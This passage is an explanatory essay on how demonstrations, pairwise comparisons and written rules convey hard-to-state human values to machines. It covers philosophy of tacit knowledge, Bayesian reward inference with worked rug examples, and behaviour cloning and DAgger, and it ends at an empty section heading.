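# Demonstrations, pairwise comparisons and written rules as ways to teach machines values people cannot fully state

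## Knowing how, knowing that, and three ways to teach a machine

People who build machine-learning systems have three main ways of telling a system what they want. They can give it examples of the task, have people judge which of two results is better, or write down rules. All three draw on human competence, much of which people cannot fully put into words. Philosophers and sociologists call this kind of competence tacit knowledge. They were arguing about it long before anyone tried to pass it to a computer, and their arguments bear on what to expect from each method.

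A woman whose father has just died is telling a friend about his last week, and for the third time she has come back to the evening when she did not ring the doctor. Plenty of people would respond well in the friend's place. A film of one of them might show him letting her go over it once more, then putting a hand on her arm and asking what her father had been like that summer. If he watched films of two other people in the same position, he could probably say at once which of them did better, though if pressed for a reason he might say only that the other one came in too soon. If asked for instructions, he might write that the friend should let her talk, avoid offering solutions, and step in when she starts to blame herself. That is decent advice, but it fails when she needs to say the self-reproach aloud to somebody who will not argue with it.

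The film is a demonstration, a recorded example of a person or system doing the task, which a learner can copy or interpret. The verdict on the two films is a pairwise comparison, a judgment that one of two results is better, usually without reasons. The instructions are a written rule, an explicit statement of what someone wants. A written rule can also be a program.

A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does; the friend's policy determines whether he speaks or keeps quiet, given her words and her face. A trajectory is one sequence of observations and actions, such as the whole of that conversation. A reward function gives each trajectory a number for how good it is. A reward function that a programmer writes by hand counts as a written rule, and one that a machine learns from people's judgments is called a reward model.

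Demonstrations can train a policy directly to predict what the demonstrator did in each recorded situation (behavior cloning), or they can serve as evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Comparisons usually train a reward model, which then scores the policy's attempts during training. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that researchers often interpret the different signals through a single assumption: people choose, with some noise, whatever scores highest on their own reward function.

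### Why having the rule is not enough

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is the case, and that no amount of the second adds up to the first. His paper is the classic attack on the tempting idea that competence consists of facts and rules, and so can be passed on by writing down enough of them.

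Ryle's main argument is a regress. Suppose an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable rule. Considering rules is itself something people do well or badly, since they may think of a fitting rule or a useless one. To do it intelligently, they would first have to consider another rule about which rules to consider, and before that another, so no intelligent act could ever begin. He compares this to everybody hoping to borrow money when nobody has any. Some actions must therefore be intelligent in how they are done, without any theorising beforehand.

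In his more everyday version, a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule, maxim and trick he can think of. The opponent learns them all by heart and still plays stupidly. He may not think of the right maxim when he needs it. If he does, he may not see that it fits the position, or how to act on it.

Ryle thinks it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and he does not object to written rules such as recipes. But he argues that people extract such principles from a practice somebody already knows how to carry on, and that the principles are mainly useful to beginners. He calls them "banisters for toddlers". Someone may know how to behave at a funeral and still give poor advice about it, because advising also takes the ability to abstract, to express and to impress. Anyone who asks experts for rules therefore relies on those abilities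 as well as on the expertise. Ryle says people learn skills through exercises, corrected by criticism and guided by examples and precepts. Criticism, examples and precepts closely resemble comparisons, demonstrations and written rules, and he expected a teacher to use them together.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made a stronger claim, that people cannot state some of what they know at all. In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, Polanyi (1964) observes that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. Most cyclists have no idea what keeps them upright. A rider who is tipping by an angle α should steer into a curve, on the side of the tilt, whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed, but this formula does not help someone learning to ride. Similarly, people who put on spectacles that swap left and right know exactly how to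 correct for what they see, but they still cannot walk across the room because applying the correction takes too long. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton learned to find his way about in inverting spectacles by persisting in wearing them for eight days.

Polanyi cites an experiment, published by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary in 1949, as evidence that people in these cases could not say more just by trying harder. They showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked, they could not say which syllables those were. Because the experimenters knew the answer, they could check that the subjects had knowledge they could not report. This knowledge is far simpler than tact with the bereaved. Polanyi extends the lesson to teaching, where a pupil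 who has a teacher's advice and example must still discover by trial and error something the teacher could not tell him.

### Rules, examples and what people share

The difficulty arises even when the rule is plain, not only with things too quick or too bodily to describe. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which someone learns to extend the series 2, 4, 6, 8 on the instruction "Add 2". He does it correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that he is going on as before. Everything he had done until then fitted both our understanding of the rule and his. Having him say "I'm adding 2 each time" beforehand would not have helped, because he would have to apply those words too.

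McDowell still thinks we are right to be confident about what our neighbours will do after 1000. In his view, this confidence rests on a shared sense of what is similar to what, and on the common interests and responses that make up a way of life. He thinks we misdescribe it when we imagine a mechanism in each person's head working out the consequences of the rule.

The case of the pupil counts against teaching by examples as much as against teaching by rules, though it is usually cited against rules. The pupil had written five hundred correct numbers, and these did not determine the next one. McDowell is struck by how little instruction human pupils need. They are shown what to do in a few instances, with some explanation of why, and then go on correctly to new cases. His explanation is that such teaching alters and enriches sensitivities the pupil already has, against a background of common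 human nature. A machine's sense of similarity comes from its design and earlier training, so a teacher cannot assume that the same few instances will have the same effect on it.

McDowell, writing about virtue, further concludes that knowing how to live well cannot be codified, because however subtle the code, applying it mechanically will in some cases strike its own author as wrong. In his example, which is close to the one above, a man skips a pleasant party to talk to a friend who is in trouble and open to being comforted. A concern for friends and a fact about this friend explain what he did. But other facts were also present, and other concerns might have been relevant to them. A third person, for example, might have had a claim on him that evening. On this account, the kind man is able to see which fact matters here, and no ranking of concerns drawn up in advance will replace that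 ability.

How much this proves depends on how much one includes in a virtue. McDowell assumes that real kindness leads only to right conduct, so it has to include a sense of fairness and, in the end, every other virtue. On a more modest view, kindness gives a person one reason among several, which other reasons may outweigh. A rule such as "a friend's distress counts in favour of staying" then looks quite easy to write, but it is still hard to write down how much weight that reason should have in a particular case.

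The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu attributed abilities of this sort to the habitus, a system of lasting dispositions that a person acquires by taking part in a practice and can carry over to new situations. According to Loïc Wacquant's *A Concise Genealogy and Anatomy of Habitus* (2016), Bourdieu wanted to avoid treating conduct as either the mechanical result of social structure or the deliberate pursuit of goals. Someone who grew up going to wakes will usually know how to behave at one in a house he has never entered, without consulting a rule or forming a plan. If Bourdieu is right, instructions from such a person, or a film of him at a single wake, leave out most of what formed his dispositions.

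The sociologist Harry Collins complains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that all of this has gone under one name. He distinguishes three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for no deep reason, because people keep secrets or don't realise that you need telling. The friend, for example, may not have heard that the dead man had asked his daughter not to ring the doctor. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, such as balance on a bicycle or the timing of a hand on an arm. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and includes what this family would regard as an intrusion. Collins holds that people could in principle spell out the relational and somatic kinds. He says that no one can spell out the collective kind as far as we can foresee, but he allows that some genius might prove him wrong.

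Most real skills mix these kinds. In Collins's analysis, a machine will be able to do much of a master baker's work, but not judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because the people who eat the bread set that standard. Polanyi's bicycle formula is useless to a human learner, who cannot measure an angle and work out a radius while trying to stay upright, but a machine with the right sensors and motors might well steer by it. Written rules could therefore teach a machine some things they fail to teach people, though one would expect them to work least well for the collective kind. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that across seven creative fields, written criteria predict shared judgments less well than a model trained on the judgments themselves. This shortfall is known as the articulability gap,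 though they do not claim that it is tacit knowledge.

### The case for knowing how as knowing that

Ryle's distinction was the received view for half a century before it came under serious attack. Stanley and Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Part of their case is linguistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* explains. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows a fact that answers a question. "Mary knows how to make pasta" seems to have the same form, so it should be true if Mary knows, of at least one way to make pasta, that she could make it that way.

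They also have an answer to the regress. Ryle's argument requires that using a piece of knowledge always involves first contemplating it, and that contemplating it also takes know-how. But a driver who knows that the light ahead is red can brake without deliberately contemplating that proposition. If contemplation happens automatically, it takes no skill, and the regress stops at the first step.

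This seems to succeed against the argument as Ryle worded it, but later critics have rebuilt the argument. A person can intelligently apply the right maxim rather than a wrong one without deciding to, and if applying it intelligently also requires know-how, the regress starts again. Stanley has since appealed to automatic mechanisms to stop the regress. *Problems with Intellectualism* replies that such mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilful action, and the dispute is still open.

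The intellectualist's account of a learner who has the fact but lacks the skill matters more for teaching. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and truly tells me, "That is a way in which you could swim too." I believe her, so I know the fact, but I still can't swim. Intellectualists usually reply that I know the fact in the wrong way, because I grasp it by looking, whereas a swimmer grasps it under what they call a practical mode of presentation. Critics find this idea obscure, or suspect that it brings know-how back under another name. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to defend it by comparing a practical grasp of a task to a computer program, which breaks the task down into elementary operations that the system can already carry out.

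If Stanley and Williamson are right, the theory of mind would change considerably, because skill would have a content that is true or false and Ryle's fundamental divide between skills and facts would disappear. The swimming instructor would still have the same problem. Her sentence expresses the fact the pupil needs but does not convey it in the form he needs, so he has to get into the water. Pavese's comparison explains why, because instructions work only for a learner who can already carry out the parts. Both sides therefore predict the same difficulty for someone choosing between demonstrations, comparisons and written rules, but they disagree about what to call what the learner still lacks.

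### Skill and value

A machine might pick up two things from the comforting friend: his skill at timing an interruption and his care for the woman he is talking to. A salesman of expensive funerals could have the same skill without caring about her.

*Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* (Dougherty, 2020) traces how Ryle came to distinguish virtue from skill. In the 1940s he treated virtue as a kind of skill. By 1958 he had noticed that someone can be good at tennis without caring about doing well at it, whereas someone who doesn't care about right and wrong lacks moral knowledge. In his last paper on the subject, in 1972, he concluded that virtue is hardly knowledge of any kind, though people do learn it. He also saw a difficulty in teaching it, because a parent who feigns indignation to instruct a child is showing the child sham indignation. It is hard to say how far this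 applies to demonstrations staged for a machine, but someone who acts out patience for a camera is at least not doing quite what a patient person does.

Whether or not a machine can care about anything, people can test which ends its conduct serves in situations unlike those in its training. But behaviour reflects both skill and values, which are hard to separate. A friend who interrupts at a bad moment may be clumsy, or he may have had enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the absurd hypothesis that people systematically work against their own wishes. An observer therefore has to assume something about how competent people are before inferring what they want from their conduct. Comparisons have a related weakness. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, people construct their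 preferences from reasons and values, using concepts such as kindness or intrusion, and a bare verdict that one film is better than another preserves none of these.

Each of these ways of teaching a machine raises three questions. How much did the machine learn, and was it the skill, the sense of which ends matter, or some of each? What did the method fail to convey? And what did the machine already need to know to make use of the demonstrations, comparisons or rules? The last question is easy to overlook because human teachers seldom have to ask it. Their pupils have bodies like their own and have lived among other people for years.

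## A robot and a rug: what each signal says about a goal

If people's choices roughly follow their reward functions, researchers can interpret demonstrations, comparisons and written rules with the same calculation. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) worked out a general form of it for robots in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each signal as a choice from a set of options. Interpreting the signal requires knowing what else the person could have chosen and which robot movements each option corresponds to.

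The choice set is the set of options a person chooses from. When someone compares two films of a robot, the choice set is explicit and consists of the two films. When someone gives a demonstration, it is implicit, and Jeon and colleagues take it to be all the paths the person could have shown. The grounding links each option to the trajectories it refers to. A demonstrated path is already a trajectory, but with a sentence like "Avoid the rug", we have to know which paths fit it before we can work out how much reward it earns.

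Many other signals fit the same scheme. When someone switches a robot off, they could have let it carry on, so the robot can infer that they preferred stopping there to the rest of its planned path. An engineer who writes a reward function by hand is also choosing it from all the reward functions they might have written. Jeon and colleagues interpret that choice through the behaviour the reward function produces in the training environments, the only places where the engineer has checked it. The robot then treats the reward function as evidence of what the engineer wanted, and stays uncertain about what to do in other environments.

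The formula for the person's choice is:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The left side is the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from the choice set C. The grounding ψ turns the option into a trajectory, so r(ψ(c)) is that trajectory's reward, or the average reward if the option fits several trajectories. The sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set and makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is large they nearly always choose the best option. With β = 1 and two options whose rewards differ by 1, they pick the better one about 73% of the time.

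Jeon and colleagues defend the exponential form by assuming that people fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The formula follows if one assumes as little else as possible, which technically means taking the distribution with the greatest entropy. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. For two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to train reward models.

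The formula gives the probability of a person's choice under a given goal. To infer the goal from the choice, the robot uses Bayes' theorem. It multiplies the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability of the person's choice under that candidate, then rescales the results to add up to one.

### Three signals about one rug

Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a grid that contains a rug and a goal. The robot does not know how much the person cares about keeping off the rug, keeping it clean, or reaching the goal. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, the robot can discard every reward function on which walking on the rug is good. It learns nothing about the goal, because both paths end there. If the person instead demonstrates a path around the rug to the goal, the robot can also discard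 reward functions on which reaching the goal is bad or dirtying the rug is good, because the person could have shown paths that stop short of the goal or graze the rug.

A smaller example, not taken from the paper and using invented numbers, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has only three paths and three hypotheses about what the person wants. The table gives the reward of each path under each hypothesis.

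| Hypothesis | Path A: over the rug to the goal | Path B: round the rug to the goal | Path C: off the rug, never arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1: both matter | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| H2: only the rug matters | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| H3: only the goal matters | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot starts with equal probabilities for the three hypotheses and assumes β = 1. Its probabilities afterwards depend on what the person does. Some rows don't add up to one because of rounding.

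| What the person does | H1 | H2 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers path B to path A | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Demonstrates path B | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Says "stay off the rug" instead of "go to the goal" | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrates path B when path A was impossible | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The comparison is evidence against H3, under which the two paths are equally good and the person would choose B only half the time. It cannot distinguish H1 from H2, because B beats A by the same margin under both. The demonstration helps distinguish them because the person could also have shown path C. They would have shown B with probability 0.42 if they cared only about the rug, and 0.67 if they cared about both. The first probability is lower because C is just as good as B for someone who cares only about the rug.

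The instruction "stay off the rug" fits paths B and C, and "go to the goal" fits A and B. Under H1, the average reward is 1 for the paths that fit "stay off the rug" and 1.5 for those that fit "go to the goal". A person who cared about both would therefore say "go to the goal" more often than not. If the person instead says "stay off the rug", the robot shifts its belief towards H2. If H1 is correct, this sincere instruction has made the robot's belief less accurate.

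What the rule leaves out can mislead the robot enough to change what it does. In a room with no way round the rug, the robot must either cross it or stop short. After the instruction, it still expects slightly more reward from crossing, 0.55 against 0.45. But if it had assumed a more careful speaker (β = 2), the probability of H2 would rise to 0.58 and the robot would stop short, even though a person who cared about both would have wanted it to cross.

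Two repairs are possible, and both require the robot to know more beforehand. One, used by Jeon and colleagues, is to ground "avoid the rug" only in paths that run from start to goal. In the small example, only path B would then fit the instruction, and the probabilities would be 0.36, 0.36 and 0.29, close to those from the comparison. But this grounding assumes that the robot is supposed to reach the goal, which the speaker didn't say.

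The other repair is to consider more of the things the person could have said. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. Jeon and colleagues argue that it should not, because somebody who wanted it to keep still would have said so. Suppose the person in the example could also have said "stay where you are", which fits only path C. Hearing "stay off the rug" then gives 0.32, 0.38 and 0.30, and most of the distortion disappears. Human listeners consider such alternatives without noticing, but a machine needs a list of them and a grounding for each. So does a language model given a written principle, which has to be grounded in the replies that would comply with it.

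### What else the person could have done

The last row of the table shows how much the inference depends on the choice set. If a sofa stood on the rug, nobody could take path A, and the person's demonstration of path B would show only that they preferred it to path C. The probability that they care about the rug at all (H1 plus H2) should then fall slightly, from 0.67 to 0.65. A robot that doesn't know about the sofa will instead raise it to 0.72, because it assumes the person could have crossed the rug.

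Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapping catches his eye, and he never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes he saw both will conclude that he likes bright packaging and higher prices.

They also simulated a person who thinks a demonstrated path must end at the goal. In one grid, every path to the goal was long and ran through lava, so the person demonstrated one of those. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so it misjudged how bad lava was. The behaviour it then chose earned 0.666 less true reward than the behaviour it would have chosen with the right choice set. In the worst case, the person's best option looks to the robot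 like the worst one available, and the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

Some errors of this kind do no harm. When Freedman and colleagues drew the two choice sets at random, the median loss was zero for every type of mismatch, though the average loss was sometimes much higher. They also proved that the errors cancel out on average if the person would make the same choice from either set and the two sets are as likely to be swapped as not. Real blind spots, such as the shopper's, are not random in this way.

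Demonstrations also pose a practical difficulty. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) argues that the formula usually cannot be applied to them directly, because the set of paths somebody might have shown is enormous and possibly infinite. Researchers therefore approximate the sum. They still use the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), for example, describes six kinds of feedback by their choice sets and groundings.

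### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

A demonstration rules out many possible goals at once, and a comparison can settle a particular doubt, so it makes sense to use both. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that starts with demonstrations and then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories, choosing each pair for how much the answer is likely to reveal. The paper proves that this order yields at least as much information as asking the questions first, because a demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, but a robot that already has one can ask better questions.

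The proof assumes that the demonstrator follows the noisy-choice formula and that the robot picks the questions it expects to learn most from. The system also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features engineers listed beforehand, such as the distance to an obstacle, so the robot only has to learn the weights. If a person cares about something missing from the list, neither demonstrations nor comparisons will teach the robot about it.

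In simulation, the robot's estimate after one demonstration and 10 comparisons was as accurate as its estimate after 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar-landing task and 20 in a reaching task. The order of demonstrations and comparisons made a small but consistent difference. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, the robot did worse with three than with one.

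Bıyık and colleagues then asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target while keeping low and avoiding a block. Each person taught it once with five demonstrations, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They thought the arm did the task better after the mixed training and said they would rather use that method again (p < 0.05 for both). They did not find the mixed method significantly easier (p = 0.297), and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question. After training on demonstrations alone, the arm often made no attempt to reach the target, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the block. This is decent evidence for adding comparisons to demonstrations, but the study did not test the order of the two with real people.

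Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated grids, where demonstrations were most informative early on and comparisons later. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain this shift in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most when there were five queries of each kind, but comparisons narrow them most when feedback is unlimited and the teacher is perfectly reliable. This is because people can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones, while a demonstration only shows that the best path is better than the others from the same starting point.

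They also proved that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For example, nobody can show a robot how much rugs matter in a house without rugs. When Larian and colleagues had an algorithm choose informative environments and queries, the learned rewards worked almost perfectly in new layouts. Rewards learned from the same number of queries spread at random did worse.

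### Telling goals from mistakes

All these methods assume that people are more likely to choose what is better by their own standards. Someone who demonstrates path B may want to reach the goal and spare the rug, and be fairly good at getting what they want. Or they may want to avoid the goal and ruin the rug, and be reliably bad at it. The formula gives every choice the same probability under both explanations, because reversing the signs of both β and r leaves their product unchanged. Only the assumption that β is positive rules out the second explanation.

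Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the general argument that behavior alone doesn't determine a person's reward function. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy. Any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces exactly that policy, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the same policy. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the observer can define the planner to fit those too.

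Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function, and by this measure the absurd explanations are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and merely follows the policy. In another, the person is rewarded for whatever they do next and greedily collects the reward. Once a program describes the policy, either explanation adds only a few lines of code.

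A sensible explanation has to record where people go wrong and by how much. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, for example, an irrelevant number changed what people would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. They argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible explanation is therefore longer than the absurd ones, though the explanation that a person wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse is about as simple as the sensible one.

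They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly reasonable planning, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions, which is close to McDowell's point about the pupil who adds 2.

The argument leaves open how much an observer has to assume. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accept the impossibility result and try to infer rewards with modest extra assumptions. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. A neural network learns how the demonstrator plans, and the method then infers the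 reward from the demonstrator's behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated agents in small grids. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to nearby temptations. When the network had learned from tasks with known rewards, acting on the rewards it inferred in other tasks earned an average of 89.5% of the maximum. When it instead started from the assumption that demonstrators were near-optimal, the average was about 85 to 86%. Treating every demonstrator as perfectly rational gave 67.0%, and treating them all as noisily rational, as in Jeon and colleagues' formula, gave 79.7%. When Shah and colleagues removed both the known rewards and the near-optimality assumption, the result fell to about zero, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

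So added assumptions about human error can separate goals from mistakes, at least for simulated people whose errors are fairly mild. Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because the network was a poor substitute for exact planning. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner reached 98.1% and the learned planners reached about 86 or 87%, a loss larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

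The assumptions about how people behave need not be perfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that a tiny error in the model of the person can in theory cause a large error in the inferred reward, but only in a contrived case. In its experiments, the inferred rewards improved steadily as the model came closer to how people behave. A bias can even help if it is known. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the path doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, revealing which one it is.

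Some biases remain a problem. Many people would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both payments were a month away. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), the behaviour of people who discount the future this way does not reveal enough about their reward function to determine which policy would be best for them.

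How much this matters depends on the machine's purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a machine that only has to imitate someone can work with a false account of that person's goals, as long as the account helps it do so. A false account is not good enough if the machine is supposed to find out what the person really wants.

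## Cloned drivers and pilots that drift off course

Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict an expert's actions without inferring what the expert wants. If the predictions are good enough, the machine should do what the expert does, whatever the expert's reasons.

Researchers turned to this method because they could not get the rules by asking experts. In *Building symbolic representations of intuitive real-time skills from performance data*, Michie and Camacho (1994) observe that people who can control something in real time usually cannot explain how they do it. But given enough recordings of a trained expert, a program could work out rules that behaved much like the expert when a computer ran them. Michie and Camacho called these rule-based programs clones. The method worked first on balancing a pole and then on flying a simulated aircraft. This suggests that a program given enough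 recordings of cycling might be able to write down some of what Polanyi's cyclist cannot put into words.

### An autopilot made from ninety flights

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) recorded people flying a simulator and had a program turn the log into an autopilot. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, flew out, turned twice, lined up with the runway and landed. Whenever a pilot moved a control, the simulator logged the action and the state of the aircraft, for a total of about 90,000 records.

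A program called C4.5 turned these records into decision trees, which are nested if-then rules. The researchers divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees per stage, one each for the elevators, the rollers (which bank the aircraft), the thrust and the flaps. They kept the pilots' data separate, because one pilot may hold a steady altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators.

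Some of the learned rules were very short. During take-off, one clone pulled back hard on the stick if the plane was moving and its elevation reading was 4 or less, and otherwise kept the pitch level. Because the clone reproduced a human response delay, the nose kept rising to about 11, close to where the pilot usually put it. In turns, the rules for the rollers and the elevators produced a coordinated bank although neither referred to the other. The clones also flew very smoothly, apparently because simplifying the trees removed many of the pilots' slips.

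Much of this competence came from the researchers rather than the demonstrations. They chose the seven stages and wrote the code that switched between them. They also had to guess what the pilot was responding to with each action, because, as Bain and Sammut admit, there is no way to know. Pilots take at least a second to react to something sudden, and they often anticipate, so the researchers paired each action with the state of the aircraft some time earlier.

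The clones could also fail entirely in situations outside the range of their training data, because their rules tied actions directly to situations and contained nothing about what the actions were for. Adding noise during training helped somewhat. Later researchers tried to learn the goals separately from the actions that achieve them. In one system, an expert supplied numbers for how strongly each control affects each goal, so the expert still had to do some of the explaining that cloning was supposed to make unnecessary.

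### Five minutes of steering

Around the same time, Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University was training a small neural network to steer a converted Chevrolet van. As he reported in *ALVINN*, the network first learned from simulated pictures of roads. Generating 1,200 pictures took about six hours, and the training did not always carry over to real roads. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes how a network trained on gentle simulated curves had trouble with a sharp real one.

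The next version, described in Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned from a human driver. The network receives a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and passes it through five hidden units to 30 outputs, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes while the network learned to produce the driver's steering direction from the current image. The network could then drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour for up to half a mile, including on stretches of road it had not been trained on.

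The driver's images alone were not enough to train the network. A person steers down the middle of the road, so the camera never records the van heading for the verge, but the van will sometimes stray there when the network is driving, and the network has to steer it back. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, it worked out how to steer back to the point ahead that the driver had been aiming for.

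The driver never demonstrated these recoveries. The network learned to follow the road by imitating a person, but its examples of returning to the road came from geometry that Pomerleau had written down. This was possible because the rule for steering a van back on course is easy to state. Nobody has a similar formula for how a friend who has interrupted a bereaved woman too soon should put it right.

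The network also learned which parts of the image to use. This made it more flexible than a German system of the period, which reached 60 miles per hour on the autobahn by tracking features programmers had picked, such as lane markings. But it could also learn to rely on a ditch that happened to run along one side of the road, a fault researchers now call causal confusion.

### How small errors grow

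Cloned drivers in general need examples of recovery, as ALVINN did. Suppose one makes a slight steering error and ends up a little left of centre. The recordings contain few views from there, so its next action is less reliable and may take it further left, where there are no recorded views. Better drivers make fewer errors, so they may provide fewer useful examples of recovery. Researchers use the term covariate shift for the mismatch between the situations in the training data and the ones the learner gets into.

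Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate their result as follows:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a run of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. ε is the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's in the situations the expert encounters. The T² arises because the learner has T chances to make its first error, and that error can raise the cost of up to T steps. Ross and colleagues note that the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems.

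For example, suppose that ε is 0.001 and a run has 100 steps. If the learner never recovers from its first error, the probability that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.999^t. Adding this up over the 100 steps gives about 4.9 bad steps per run on average. About one run in ten contains an error, and about half the steps in those runs are bad. If each error instead affects only the step on which it happens, the average is 0.1 bad steps. Doubling the length of the run raises the first average to about 18.8 and the second only to 0.2.

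Both learners would score 99.9% if someone tested their predictions on fresh recordings of the expert, so one has to let them drive to tell them apart.

Ross and colleagues also give a better bound, for a learner whose error rate is low in the situations it gets into itself:

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the learner's error rate in the situations it reaches by its own actions, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. If the expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before.

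### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

To get a low error rate in the learner's own situations, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let this policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those situations.
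4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In step 2, the expert may also take some of the actions, so a poor early policy does not spend all its time in situations a better one would never reach.

DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that the kart could fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and the learner was a simple linear controller working from a small image. With plain cloning, the kart fell off just as often however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were much alike and did not show how to recover. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds of training. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

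In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could look ahead in the game. The stages were about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. More demonstrations again did not help plain cloning. Ross and colleagues explained that the expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the learner had no examples of what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger learned to get unstuck because it had been stuck in earlier rounds and had been trained on what the expert would do in those positions. Its average distance reached about 3,000 units.

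Unlike plain demonstration, DAgger requires the expert to judge situations they would never have entered. A planning program can do this indefinitely. A person has to say how to steer a kart that the learner has driven to the edge of the track, without feeling how the kart responds. If the skill is tacit, this may be hard to do well, since being able to drive is different from being able to comment on someone else's driving. Letting a half-trained policy take the wheel can also be dangerous outside a game. In a later variant, HG-DAgger, a person watches the machine and takes over the controls when it seems about to fail. The expert is then demonstrating again, but starting from a situation the learner got into.

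### When cloning is enough

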